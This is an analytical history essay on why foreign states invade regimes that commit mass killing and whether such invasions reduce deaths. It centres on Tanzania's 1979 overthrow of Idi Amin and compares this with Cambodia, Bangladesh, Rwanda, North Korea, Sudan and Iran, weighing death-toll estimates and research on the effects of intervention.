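The war deaths in the table, which are OnWar's figures, total about 4,000. Even the lowest common estimate of Amin's killings, 100,000 in just over eight years, averages three times that many a year. The war therefore caused only a small part of Uganda's losses.

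### Why a poor country could win

Tanzania was one of the poorest countries in the world, but it had more people than Uganda and called up many reservists and militia. It also faced an army that no longer functioned as a military force. Amin's purges had left officers afraid of each other, and many soldiers spent their time smuggling, extorting money and running businesses. One of Amin's commanders, Bernard Rwehururu, alleged that officers sent to Libya to buy bombs left the fuses behind in Benghazi. Whole formations withdrew against orders, including a battalion that had fought Amin's security agents the year before.

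Amin had held his army together with money, which was running short. The United States had stopped buying Ugandan coffee, which reduced the foreign currency he used to reward his soldiers.

The Tanzanians also had better artillery. Their Katyusha rocket launchers, which Ugandans called *Saba Saba*, outranged Amin's guns, and the noise frightened soldiers and civilians alike. Lowman reports a common rumour that some of these weapons came from a stockpile in Tanzania for the struggle against white rule in South Africa, a struggle Amin himself had supported. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani says Britain also sent arms to Obote's fighters through Tanzania, according to *Mamdani's bombshell book explodes Yoweri Museveni, Idi Amin myths*, Nation's article on his book *Slow Poison*.

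Some details deserve caution. According to The Citizen's *Remembering Uganda War*, Nyerere allowed only two foreign journalists at the front, Tony Avirgan and Martha Honey, so the best-known account comes from the Tanzanian side. The stories from Amin's side come largely from defeated soldiers with reasons to blame each other. Some claim that Tanzania bribed officers to retreat, and others that a tank crew deliberately ran over their own general.

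Lowman argues that Amin's regime, though weak, would not have fallen soon without foreign defeat. Amin had survived mutinies and coup attempts for eight years, the armed exiles were few, and most of the civil service still worked. Mobutu's government in neighbouring Zaire went through a similar decline and lasted until the 1990s. Amin's generals might have removed him, but that had been true since at least 1974. The argument is persuasive, and it suggests that foreign defeat shortened his rule, perhaps by years.

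### Nyerere's two wars

The OAU's charter required its members to respect each other's sovereignty and stay out of each other's internal affairs. Nyerere answered that Tanzania was fighting one war, to drive out an invader and make sure he could not return, while Ugandans were fighting another, to overthrow their own dictator. Vietnam's ambassador had made almost exactly the same argument about Cambodia to the UN Security Council in January.

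The first part of this argument was strong. Amin had seized Tanzanian land, and a defender may reasonably push an attacker back from positions that threaten the border. The advance to Kampala is harder to justify as self-defence, although Amin's refusal to drop his claim and the arrival of Libyan troops helped Nyerere's case. The second part was truer than Vietnam's version, because there was a real exile movement and the early plan left it to take the capital. But the exiles could not take it, so the Tanzanian army did.

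Roberts (2014), in *The Uganda–Tanzania War, the Fall of Idi Amin*, used British diplomatic papers to show that Nyerere first hid the invasion from the world and justified it only later. He had called Amin a murderer since 1971 and refused to sit at a table with him, but he did not claim a right to invade a country to stop the killing there. That claim would have alarmed every African government with abuses to hide, and many others with weak borders.

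African leaders had done little about Amin before the war. *Ghosts of Kampala*, in the London Review of Books, says that heads of state applauded him at the OAU summit in Khartoum in the summer of 1978, and names the presidents of Tanzania, Zambia and Botswana as honourable exceptions. Once the fighting began, the OAU tried to mediate without naming an aggressor. Mozambique sent about 800 soldiers to help Tanzania. Sudan and Nigeria criticised the invasion at the next summit, in July 1979, because they feared the precedent. Roberts concludes that most leaders quietly welcomed Amin's fall and overlooked the breach of the charter.

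They could do so partly because, as he points out, the Cold War played little part in this conflict. No great power had an interest in restoring Amin. Uganda's new government took its seat at the United Nations without a struggle, while the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat.

### How many people Amin's government killed

Two of Amin's former ministers, Wanume Kibedi and Edward Rugumayo, gave the earliest widely cited estimate of the deaths. The International Commission of Jurists reported in 1977 that both put the number for the first two years at 80,000 to 90,000 or more. Human Rights Watch estimates that security forces killed about 10,000 people in the first year. If both estimates are right, at least 70,000 people died in the second year.

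That is hard to reconcile with what historians know about those years. Lowman describes massacres of hundreds of soldiers at a time in 1971, and of some 600 prisoners at Mutukula early in 1972. After that, the regime mostly abducted and killed people individually. Soldiers also killed many civilians in the south-west after the failed invasion of 1972, and few of those deaths left records. Still, these killings would not easily add up to 70,000. The ministers had broken with Amin and had no means of counting the dead, so their figure shows little more than that informed people thought the killing was vast.

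Later estimates of deaths under Amin range from 100,000 to 500,000. Amnesty International told a US Senate subcommittee in June 1978 that 300,000 had died, while Daily Monitor's *How many people did Amin really kill?* attributes an estimate of 500,000 to Amnesty and exile organisations. These are guesses by people who followed Uganda closely. No survey of graves or reconstruction from censuses, such as researchers did for Cambodia, supports them.

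Some recent scholars have also questioned the picture of Amin as a lone monster. Mamdani, who was among the Asians expelled in 1972, says in Geeska's *Mahmood Mamdani* (2026) that Amin was brutal, but not in the way the media portrayed him. He argues that the most extreme portrayals began only after Amin turned against Britain and Israel, which had helped him to power. The anthropologist Mark Leopold similarly distrusts writers who seem eager to demonise Amin, though Open Letters Review's *Idi Amin by Mark Leopold* complains that this makes Leopold too gentle on him. The reviewer points out that plenty of other men served in the same British colonial regiment and did not go on to ruin a country.

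The historian Derek Peterson asks why so many Ugandans worked hard for the regime, and argues that it appealed to their patriotism. Adima points out in *Book Review*, and Peterson readily admits, that the book offers no new knowledge about the terror itself. This work gives good reason to distrust the highest death tolls and the more lurid stories, but it does not provide a better estimate.

Lowman, who deals with the killing most directly, thinks the state was weak and that Amin often did not know who was killing whom. Orders went out by radio or word of mouth, and soldiers interpreted them as they liked. Civilians denounced their neighbours out of malice, and security agents stole the cars of the people they arrested. In 1974 Amin ordered an inquiry into disappearances. Hundreds of people testified, but he shelved the report.

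Amin was still responsible, because he promoted and protected the worst killers. But if much of the violence came from soldiers, informers and private feuds, removing him would remove only part of the cause.

### Revenge

The first killings after the defeat came within weeks. When Tanzanian troops entered the northern town of Gulu, young Acholi men massacred more than a hundred people from West Nile, Amin's home region, according to researchers at Tufts University. Amin's soldiers had killed thousands of Acholi, and the young men took revenge on the victims in Gulu because of where they came from.

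In 1979 and 1980, mobs in the south-west attacked Muslims and Nubians, a community from which Amin had recruited many soldiers. The worst massacre took place at the Rwizi River after provocative speeches by Edward Rurangaranga, a politician whom Amin's men had severely injured in 1972. When the new government sent investigators, some of the alleged killers came forward without apology and listed what they had suffered under Amin.

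Ugandans did most of the looting. Witnesses told Lowman that the Tanzanians were disciplined, while fleeing soldiers and local civilians looted town after town. One of Amin's colonels recalled finding every town on the road to West Nile already wrecked and said, "It certainly wasn't Nyerere!" Over the next two years, about 80 percent of the people of West Nile fled to Sudan or Zaire. The new national army, the Uganda National Liberation Army (UNLA), killed and looted in West Nile, while Amin's former soldiers raided from across the border. At Ombaci, near the town of Arua, UNLA soldiers killed civilians sheltering at a Catholic mission. Lowman puts the dead in the thousands, but bases this on a single interview.

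### Obote's war

Lule was president for 68 days. The Front replaced him in June 1979 with Godfrey Binaisa, a lawyer, and in May 1980 a military commission friendly to Obote removed Binaisa. Obote won the election that December, but his opponents said he had stolen it. In February 1981 Museveni began a guerrilla war with the force that became the National Resistance Army (NRA). Many of its fighters, like many in Obote's army, had marched on Kampala two years earlier.

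Obote's soldiers were mostly Acholi and Langi, the groups that Amin had purged. They were badly trained, and Tufts University reports that they treated others as Amin's men had treated them. They killed people for their presumed politics, which they often inferred from ethnicity. In May 1982 Obote ordered them to stop harassing and robbing civilians, but the order made little difference. In January 1983 the army began Operation Bonanza, which devastated farms and settlements in the Luweero Triangle, the rebel area north of Kampala. Most of the deaths during Obote's second presidency seem to have occurred in this campaign.

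The NRA also killed civilians, sometimes in UNLA uniforms so that people would blame the government. In January 1984 rebels killed thirty women and children in the village of Muduuma, near Kampala. Such killings make it harder to say how many of the dead were Obote's victims.

Acholi officers resented the Langi who ran the army with Obote's favour, and soldiers began to desert to the NRA. On 27 July 1985 an Acholi general, Basilio Olara-Okello, overthrew Obote. The NRA took Kampala six months later, and the killing in the south declined sharply. Forces within Uganda ended this episode, though it took five years.

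### Deaths per year under Amin and Obote

Elliott Abrams, the US official responsible for human rights, estimated that 100,000 to 200,000 people had died under Obote's second government, a figure that Amnesty International repeated in 1985. A Library of Congress study put the toll for 1981 to 1985 at up to 500,000. Amin ruled for about 8.2 years and Obote's second government lasted about 4.6, so similar death tolls would mean a much higher annual rate under Obote.

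| Ruler | Estimated deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amin, 1971–1979 | 100,000 (lowest common estimate) | 12,000 |
| | 300,000 (Amnesty International, 1978) | 37,000 |
| | 500,000 (highest) | 61,000 |
| Obote, 1980–1985 | 100,000 (lower US estimate) | 22,000 |
| | 200,000 (higher US estimate) | 43,000 |
| | 500,000 (highest) | 109,000 |

The rate under Obote was nearly twice the rate under Amin, whether one compares the lowest estimates or the highest. The US estimate also leaves out some of Obote's last months because it appeared before he fell. But the ranges overlap a great deal, and the figures are not directly comparable. Amin mostly killed in peacetime, whereas the figures for Obote's years probably include people who died in fighting, of hunger or at the hands of rebels.

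The historian A. B. K. Kasozi, quoted by the Wilson Center, put political deaths at up to 300,000 under Amin and between 50,000 and one million in Obote's two periods combined. On these estimates, the average rate of killing probably did not fall after Amin's defeat, and may well have risen. The Wilson Center's account goes too far in concluding that Obote's toll "dwarfed" Amin's, because the lower end of Kasozi's range for Obote is far below his figure for Amin.

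Tanzania's invasion did not necessarily make Uganda worse off. Amin might have gone on killing until 1985 or later, and a civil war might have broken out under him as well. But nobody can credit the invasion with saving hundreds of thousands of lives, as one reasonably can with Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia.

### What the defeat left in place

The new army, like the old one, was divided between ethnic groups competing for control. British officers had recruited heavily from a few northern groups, mainly the Acholi, the Langi and the peoples of West Nile, and this rivalry continued after independence. Amin's coup brought West Nile soldiers to the top, and the war of 1979 put the Acholi and Langi back. Each change gave armed men reasons to fear and punish rival groups. Museveni recruited largely in the south and west, so his victory in 1986 moved control away from the northern groups. His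 government then fought a long war in the north against rebels who included the Lord's Resistance Army. The war killed an estimated 64,000 to 100,000 civilians, but Tufts University leaves it out of its list of cases because the yearly figures are too poor.

The victors also had not agreed on who should govern. The exile groups had formed their Front only weeks before Kampala fell, united mainly by the wish to be rid of Amin. Tanzania, whose economy the war had badly damaged, withdrew most of its troops by mid-1981, just as Museveni's rebellion was getting under way. Vietnam, by contrast, kept an army in Cambodia for a decade to protect the government it had installed.

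Meanwhile guns had spread across the country. Karamojong herders in the north-east emptied the barracks at Moroto of weapons, and their cattle raids became much deadlier. Around Kitgum in the north, the advancing forces armed large numbers of young men after minimal training. Some kept their weapons and never reported for duty, and others formed militias that raided West Nile.

In 1979, a second round of mass killing was not yet certain. In the district archive at Gulu, Lowman found that officials who had fled or lost their posts under Amin were back at work within months, trying to reopen police stations and prisons with almost no food or vehicles. He takes this as evidence that the state could have recovered, and that the political struggles of the following years decided the outcome. A fairer election in 1980, or an army that no single region dominated, might have prevented the war in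 Luweero. Tanzania had removed Amin, but it had neither the money nor the troops to carry out either reform.

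## Why outside powers attack such regimes, and why they usually do not

Julius Nyerere had called Amin a murderer since 1971, but Tanzania invaded Uganda only after Amin seized Tanzanian land in 1978. Governments usually know about mass killing abroad, but most never invade, for reasons that are fairly similar from case to case.

### Four conditions

A foreign army overthrows a regime only when four conditions hold at once. Some state must have a strong motive to attack, be able to win, and be willing to accept deaths on its own side, the expense and the risk of a wider war. The regime must also have no protector that blocks the attack.

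The conditions form a chain, so a regime survives if any one of them fails:

P(foreign defeat) = P(motive) × P(can win) × P(bearable cost) × P(no protector)

Each probability applies only to cases where the earlier conditions hold. Armed foreign intervention ended about 9 percent of the episodes that Conley and Hazlett studied. If all four conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 55 percent, because 0.55⁴ is about 0.09. Nobody has measured the four separately, and they are surely unequal, but foreign defeat can be rare even when none of its conditions is. If each probability fell to 45 percent, the combined probability would drop by more than half, to about 4 percent.

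The conditions also affect each other. A state that fears for its own survival will bear losses it would not accept to protect foreigners. The Soviet Union, for example, lost about 27 million people in its war with Germany.

| Case | Strong motive | Could win | Bearable cost | No protector in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Yes, it had attacked or threatened them | Yes, as a coalition | Enormous, but defeat looked worse | Yes | Overthrown, 1945 |
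| Cambodia | Yes, border raids | Yes | Yes, after a Soviet treaty | China sent no troops | Overthrown, 1979 |
| Uganda | Yes, seizure of Kagera | Yes | Heavy, but Tanzania bore it | Libya's help was too small | Overthrown, 1979 |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Yes, refugees and rivalry | Yes | Yes, after a Soviet treaty | The US and China did not fight | Pakistani rule ended |
| Rwanda, 1994 | No state had one | Probably | Governments thought not | Yes, France did not fight for it | Exile-led rebels won |
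| Stalin's Soviet Union | Only Germany, for conquest | No | No | It needed none | Mass terror ended after Stalin's death |
| Mao's China | No | Doubtful | No | Soviet alliance in the 1950s | Mao stayed in power until he died |
| North Korea since 1953 | Weak | Doubtful | No | China, and later Russia | Still in power |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, so it is easy to find the missing condition. Some entries are also matters of judgement, especially how a government would have weighed the losses and expense of a war it never seriously considered.

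### Killing at home and attacks abroad

Germany, the Khmer Rouge and Amin had all attacked their neighbours. De Waal and colleagues looked at these three defeats, India's 1971 war and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and concluded that ending genocide was neither the main motive nor the immediate objective in any of them. The attackers acted when a regime had attacked or destabilised its neighbours, or threatened a great power's interests.

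Stalin and Mao killed mostly inside their own borders, and foreign governments generally kept dealing with them. In 1933 a famine that Stalin's policies had caused killed millions of people in Ukraine and elsewhere. The United States opened diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union that November. President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, when Mao's Cultural Revolution had already killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Germany did invade the Soviet Union, but to take its land, and the British and Americans then sent Stalin weapons because they needed his army.

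A regime that attacks a neighbour is not always overthrown either. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and then stopped, because its members had achieved their agreed aim. Saddam Hussein stayed in power and killed tens of thousands of Shia and Kurds who had risen against him.

Scoring many crises by fixed rules is a fairer test than comparing eight well-known cases. Binder, in *Paths to intervention*, compared 31 humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004. He scored each from 0 to 1 on five factors: the scale of suffering, spillover into neighbouring countries (such as refugees or cross-border rebels), the target's power to resist (the size of its army and the strength of any allies), earlier involvement by international institutions, and media attention. He then looked for combinations of factors that went with strong action by the UN Security Council, meaning economic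 sanctions, peacekeepers with a mandate to use force, or military intervention.

In Binder's analysis, no single factor was enough to produce a strong response. The Council acted strongly when great suffering and earlier involvement coincided with either serious spillover or a target too weak to resist, and these combinations account for 11 of the 13 strong responses. Media attention had no consistent effect.

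| Type of crisis | Crises | Strong Council action |
|---|---|---|
| High spillover | 21 | 12 |
| Low spillover | 10 | 1 |
| Target able to resist, or with strong allies | 16 | 2 |
| Target unable to resist | 15 | 11 |

This fits the four conditions well. But Binder's definition of strong action covers much more than invasion, and the Council decides differently from a neighbour with refugees at its border. Rwanda has the highest possible score for the UN's response, even though no foreign army fought the killers there.

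### India in 1971

India's 1971 war with Pakistan is the hardest case for the claim that outside powers attack such a regime only after it has attacked its neighbours. Pakistan was killing its own citizens within its own borders. It bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, but by then India had spent months training and arming Bengali guerrillas and preparing an invasion.

The Indian government was cautious at first, although the Pakistani army's attack killed an estimated 4,000 to 6,000 civilians on the first night. Within ten days Krishnaswamy Subrahmanyam, a prominent strategist, argued in a memo that the break-up of Pakistan would alter the whole politics of South Asia and that India should keep the initiative. But P. N. Haksar, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's private secretary, had already warned her that Pakistan was a state and a UN member, and that interfering would win India little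 goodwill. *'We have to tread warily'* (Prott 2022) shows from Indian, British and American archives that the government held back from open war for more than eight months.

Over those months about ten million refugees crossed into India. *Pakistan's Forgotten Genocide* (Ganguly, 2014), a review of Gary Bass's history of the crisis, describes three pressures on Gandhi. India could not afford to keep so many refugees, especially in its volatile north-eastern states. Parliament and the public wanted her to act. Some of her advisers also saw a chance to deal Pakistan a decisive blow, though they reached that view only after other governments had refused to put real pressure on Pakistan.

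The refugees' political effect mattered as well as their number. According to The Hindu, about 90 percent of them were Hindus by the summer, and they had settled in border districts of West Bengal with large Muslim populations. The government also feared that a long guerrilla war next door would help the Naxalites, Maoist rebels already active in eastern India. According to the newspaper, these dangers motivated the government more than sympathy did.

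Prott found that India kept UN staff out of the refugee camps and urged refugees not to go home before a political settlement, while UN and American officials were quietly trying to arrange their return. Myard (2010), in *Sadruddin Aga Khan and the 1971 East Pakistani Crisis*, calls the refugees "alternately cause, pretext and occasion for the war", which seems fair. But India also had a humane reason to discourage them from returning, because the army that had driven them out was still in East Pakistan.

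The United States and China both backed Pakistan, but neither saved it. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were using Pakistan's ruler, Yahya Khan, as a secret channel to China. Ganguly reports that they helped Pakistan to get American weapons through Iran, Jordan and Turkey, encouraged China to move troops towards the Indian border, and sent a naval task force into the Bay of Bengal. He thinks China might have moved the troops if India had not signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in August. Vietnam also signed a treaty with the Soviet Union before it invaded Cambodia. In both wars, Soviet support for the attacker helped to neutralise the regime's protector.

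Most other governments sided with Pakistan on the principle of sovereignty. On 7 December the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal by 104 votes to 11. Ganguly calls this a condemnation of India, which is a little strong, but a large majority did not accept that mass killing gave a neighbour the right to invade.

India's war shows that a regime's killing at home can provoke an invasion if its consequences cross the border. But refugees give a neighbor only a motive to invade. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh within a few months. Bangladesh had reasons to invade much like India's, but its army could not expect to win, and China shielded Myanmar at the Security Council.

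### Rwanda in 1994

Rwanda's government was an easier military target than any of the others in the table. Its army was small and already at war, and militias with machetes and clubs did much of the killing. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the genocide began. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to cut the mission to about 270 people. In May it approved 5,500 troops, but governments were slow to supply them, and most arrived after the genocide had ended.

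Governments were afraid of losing soldiers in Rwanda. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, during an operation that began as famine relief, and the United States did not want to repeat the experience. Rwanda had no oil, no strategic importance and few foreign investors, and its regime had not attacked another country. With so little reason to intervene, governments were unwilling to accept even modest expected losses.

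Many officials avoided the word "genocide" because they thought it would oblige them to send troops. Conley-Zilkic, Brechenmacher and Sarkar (2016), in *Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox*, call this belief inaccurate. They point out that the United States later called the killing in Darfur, in western Sudan, genocide and found that this required no change of policy. Using the word earlier in Rwanda would have shamed governments, but probably would not have made them fight.

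The Rwandan Patriotic Front had a motive that foreign states lacked. Its core members were Tutsi whose families had fled violence that began in 1959, and whom Rwanda had refused to take back. Many had fought in Museveni's army in Uganda, and in 1990 they left it with their weapons and invaded Rwanda. Uganda gave them a rear base and supplies. French troops sent in 1990 and 1993 helped the Rwandan government hold them off, but in 1994 France did not fight to save the regime.

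Exiles also fought in the Cambodian, Ugandan and Bangladeshi wars. A regime that kills large numbers of people tends to create enemies abroad with nothing to go back to, and over time they can threaten it even when no government wants to invade. They still need a neighbour to tolerate them. The Rwandan exiles could not have built an army if Uganda had disarmed them or handed them over, and a neighbour that feared retaliation might have done so.

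### Nuclear weapons

The victims of North Korea's government have little prospect of foreign rescue. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2014 that the government had committed crimes against humanity, including extermination, murder and enslavement, and estimated that it held 80,000 to 120,000 political prisoners in camps. The country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Nuclear weapons make an invasion less likely to succeed and more dangerous for the invader. A stronger army can usually defeat a weaker one, but to overthrow a nuclear-armed government, an invader must also stop its leaders from firing their weapons. Those leaders would have little left to lose, so a threat that might be a bluff in a border dispute becomes believable when an enemy is approaching the capital. North Korea strengthened this threat in 2022 with a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack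 endangers its command system.

The invader could try to destroy the weapons first. If it has a probability p of destroying each of n warheads, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − pⁿ. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. If the invader had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the probability that at least one would survive is 92 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance, it is about 40 percent. A surviving warhead might still fail or miss, but few governments would risk a nuclear strike on Seoul or Tokyo to free people in another country.

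North Korea's survival is hard to credit to nuclear weapons alone. In 1950 it invaded the South, and American-led forces drove its army back almost to the Chinese border. China then sent hundreds of thousands of troops and saved the regime, the clearest success for a protector among these cases. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the Clinton administration considered bombing one of its reactors. American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties in its first three months, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so the expected losses were already prohibitive. North Korea gained a second protector in 2024, when it signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia.

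Several other cases suggest that nuclear weapons do protect governments. No state has ever overthrown a nuclear-armed government by invasion. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that year, and in 2011 NATO bombing helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have often cited both cases as reasons to keep their own weapons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments sent Ukraine arms but refused to enforce a no-fly zone, saying they feared war with Russia.

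In 1971 India went to war with Pakistan and split it in two. Since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, fighting between them has stayed limited, even when they exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. India's restraint may also reflect a weaker motive, because it no longer had ten million refugees as a reason for full-scale war.

There are good reasons to doubt how much nuclear weapons deter intervention. Binder did not score them separately, but his list includes three crises inside nuclear-armed states: Russia's two wars in Chechnya and the conflict in Indian Kashmir. The Security Council took no strong action in any of them, but it also took none in 11 of the 13 other crises where the target had a large army or powerful allies. Russia has a Council veto as well as a nuclear arsenal, so the effects of the two can't be separated in the Chechen cases. Stalin did not have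 the bomb until 1949, and China did not have it until 1964, after the worst of the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward.

Nuclear weapons probably make an invasion to overthrow a regime very unlikely, but most murderous regimes were unlikely to be invaded anyway. The weapons make the most difference in the few but important cases, such as Cambodia, where a neighbour would otherwise have the motive and the means to invade. If Pol Pot had been able to destroy Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam would probably have looked for another way to protect its border.

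### Can a self-interested war be humanitarian?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*, the term "humanitarian intervention" came into common use in the 1990s for the use of force in response to horrors that governments inflict on their own people. European powers had already sent forces into the Ottoman Empire in the nineteenth century to protect Christians there. Whether the wars of 1971 and 1979 count as humanitarian interventions depends on how much the motive matters.

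In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that intervention is justified against massacres that shock people's conscience. He found no purely humanitarian interventions, only "mixed cases where the humanitarian motive is one among several". He considered India's 1971 war in East Pakistan justified because India's various motives led to the course of action that the Bengalis wanted, and because India left soon afterwards.

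Nicholas Wheeler went further in *Saving Strangers* (2000). He set four minimum requirements for a humanitarian intervention: an extreme emergency, force as a last resort, proportionate means, and a high probability of a good humanitarian result. He did not require a humanitarian motive, and he held that selfish motives disqualify an intervention only if they, or the methods they lead to, undermine the rescue. By this test, Vietnam's and Tanzania's wars can count as humanitarian interventions, along with India's.

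Critics reply that an unintended rescue should not be called humanitarian, and that the label encourages governments to present wars of ambition as humanitarian. Wheeler's approach is more persuasive for judging a war that has already happened. But it does little for future victims, because motive still affects whether anyone invades, as it did in Cambodia.

The UN Charter of 1945 bans the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The accepted exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and force that the Security Council authorises. Some lawyers argue that a short war to stop a massacre does not threaten a state's territory or independence, but most reject this argument, and it is hard to maintain when the war replaces the government. Tesón (2001), in *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, defends intervention on moral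 grounds instead, arguing that a government that murders its people loses its claim to be left alone because governments exist to protect people's rights.

The ban also makes it harder to know why states fight. Vietnam and Tanzania had a legal reason to claim self-defence rather than rescue, so their silence about rescue is weak evidence that they did not care about the victims. Vietnam's earlier truce offer is stronger evidence.

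In 2005 a UN summit adopted the Responsibility to Protect. Governments agreed that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also declared themselves ready to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if a state manifestly fails to do so and peaceful means are inadequate. The agreement gave no state a new right to invade alone. It also left the vetoes of the five permanent members in place, so any of them can still protect a regime by voting no.

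The Council used this language in 2011, when it authorised all necessary measures except an occupation force to protect civilians in Libya. Russia and China abstained. NATO's campaign continued until Gaddafi fell, and de Waal and colleagues think NATO used the humanitarian mandate as cover for regime change. Russia and China later vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria, though Russia also had its own reasons to protect its ally, the Syrian government. In *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?*, Binder (2017) contrasts the strong action in Libya with the weak response in Syria, Sudan and Myanmar, and argues that such differences follow consistent patterns.

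India has become one of the sceptics. *It Is Changing After All* (2016), a paper from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reports that India still rejects the use of military means under the Responsibility to Protect. India's 1971 war would not have been lawful under that doctrine, since the Security Council never authorised it.

### Sudan, Gaza and Iran

Sudan's army has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of militias the government had used in Darfur. On 26 October 2025, after an eighteen-month siege, the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur. A UN fact-finding mission reported in February 2026 that the RSF's acts there bore the hallmarks of genocide against the Zaghawa and Fur ethnic groups. According to allAfrica's *'Hallmarks of Genocide' Found in El Fasher*, the investigators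 inferred intent from the starvation siege, the selection of victims by ethnicity and the fighters' own statements.

The UN's human rights office counted at least 6,000 people killed in the first days. Raymond (2026), in *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee, estimates that up to 60,000 were killed in October and November. The Yale research laboratory he runs based this figure on reports from the ground, UN figures and satellite images of more than 150 piles that looked like human bodies. The higher number is much less certain because nobody has been able to count the dead.

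Governments had plenty of warning. Raymond says his laboratory concluded by July 2023 that a full-scale attack on the civilians in and around El Fasher was likely, and issued nearly 70 reports during the siege. Henrys reports in *World 'failing Sudan', says Cooper as UN finds 'acts of genocide'* that Britain afterwards imposed sanctions on four RSF commanders. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds 'Hallmarks of Genocide' in Darfur* (2026) called on the Security Council to endorse a mission to protect civilians. It also called on other countries to speak out against military support for the RSF from the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group.

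The four conditions explain most of this inaction. Chad, which has taken in most of the refugees from Darfur, is poor and militarily weak. Egypt favours the Sudanese army but has not sent ground forces to retake Darfur. The RSF has a wealthy backer, and anyone who fought the RSF would be helping an army that is also accused of serious crimes. In July 2026 the UN mission opened an urgent inquiry into abuses around El Obeid, a city further east (Arab News, *UN launches urgent inquiry into Sudan's El-Obeid after finding 'hallmarks of genocide'*, 2026). In December the RSF still held El Fasher, where fewer than 70,000 of more than a million people remained (Diarra, *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan*, 2026).

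In September 2025 a different UN commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding that Israel and the United States reject. No state invaded Israel to stop the killing of Palestinians. Israel has one of the strongest armies in the region, the United States as a protector and, almost certainly, nuclear weapons. But American pressure helped bring about a ceasefire that October. This fits a pattern that Conley-Zilkic and colleagues found in the research, that outsiders have more influence over allied governments. A protector that blocks an invasion can therefore also be the state best placed to restrain the killing, if it chooses to.

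Iran is the main recent example of force against a government that had just killed large numbers of its own people. In January 2026 its security forces killed thousands of protesters, after President Trump had threatened to act if they did. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. But both attackers had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before the protests, and they again gave its nuclear and missile programmes as a main reason. Iran had no nuclear weapon to deter them, and neither Russia nor China fought for it. The attackers sent no army to occupy the country, and in March Khamenei's son succeeded him.

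## Whether military intervention reduces killing

When a foreign army attacks a murderous regime, the regime usually still holds the people the army might rescue. The attack can save them by depriving the regime of what it needs to kill, such as territory, soldiers, prisons and time. It can also speed up the killing. A government that expects to lose may move or murder its prisoners before anyone can free them, as the SS did in the winter of 1945, or kill its own people as suspected traitors, as the Khmer Rouge did in 1978.

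In *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill*, Kathman and Wood (2011) expected military intervention to increase mass killing at first and reduce it later. They think mass killing depends on how threatened the perpetrators feel and on how much they stand to lose by killing compared with their other options. An intervention makes them feel more threatened immediately. It raises the expected losses from killing only once they believe that the outsiders will stay and fight, and outsiders need time to prove that.

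Whether an attack saves lives overall depends on how long the first phase lasts. Suppose that without an attack people would go on dying at a steady rate for T months. An attack multiplies that rate by k for t months and then ends the killing. It saves lives if:

k × t < T

Vietnam took Phnom Penh in thirteen days. If the Khmer Rouge would otherwise have ruled for another year, the rate of killing would have had to be 28 times higher during the invasion to cancel the benefit. In a slow campaign, a much smaller increase would cancel it. This calculation leaves out deaths from the war itself and its aftermath, which can be numerous.

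### Studies of how fast people die

In 2005 the political scientist Matthew Krain published the first statistical study of military action during genocide. ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide* reports that it covered state-sponsored mass murder from 1955 to 1997, including politicide, the mass killing of political opponents. When one outside state or organisation challenged the perpetrators, the killing was less likely to escalate and more likely to become less severe, and each additional intervener improved the odds. Impartial missions seemed to have no effect. Coalition for Darfur's *Genocide and Statistics* (2005) quotes Krain's conclusion that fears of intervention making the killing worse "appear to be unfounded".

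Krain studied only 36 cases. Conley-Zilkic and colleagues add that his list relied on a qualitative definition of genocide and politicide, which left room for discretion about which cases to include. His most recent case was Bosnia, which predates the time when UN peacekeepers regularly had orders to protect civilians, so his result for impartial missions may be out of date.

Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman estimated the effect in 2020, using episodes from 1975 to 2008. According to Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*, they considered a hypothetical case where the perpetrators target an ethnic group, and found a 16.5 percent chance that killing would decline without a military intervention against the perpetrators and a 22 percent chance with one. If those were constant yearly chances, the average wait for a first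 decline would fall from about six years to four and a half. That is an improvement, but it would be far too slow for Rwanda, where most of the victims died within three weeks.

They found no such benefit when the victims were political opponents. They suggest, but could not test, that outsiders find it harder to tell victims from perpetrators in such cases. This result should not count for much against Vietnam's invasion, which stopped the Khmer Rouge from killing Cambodians of every kind. The study also averages over interventions of very different sizes, few of which removed a government.

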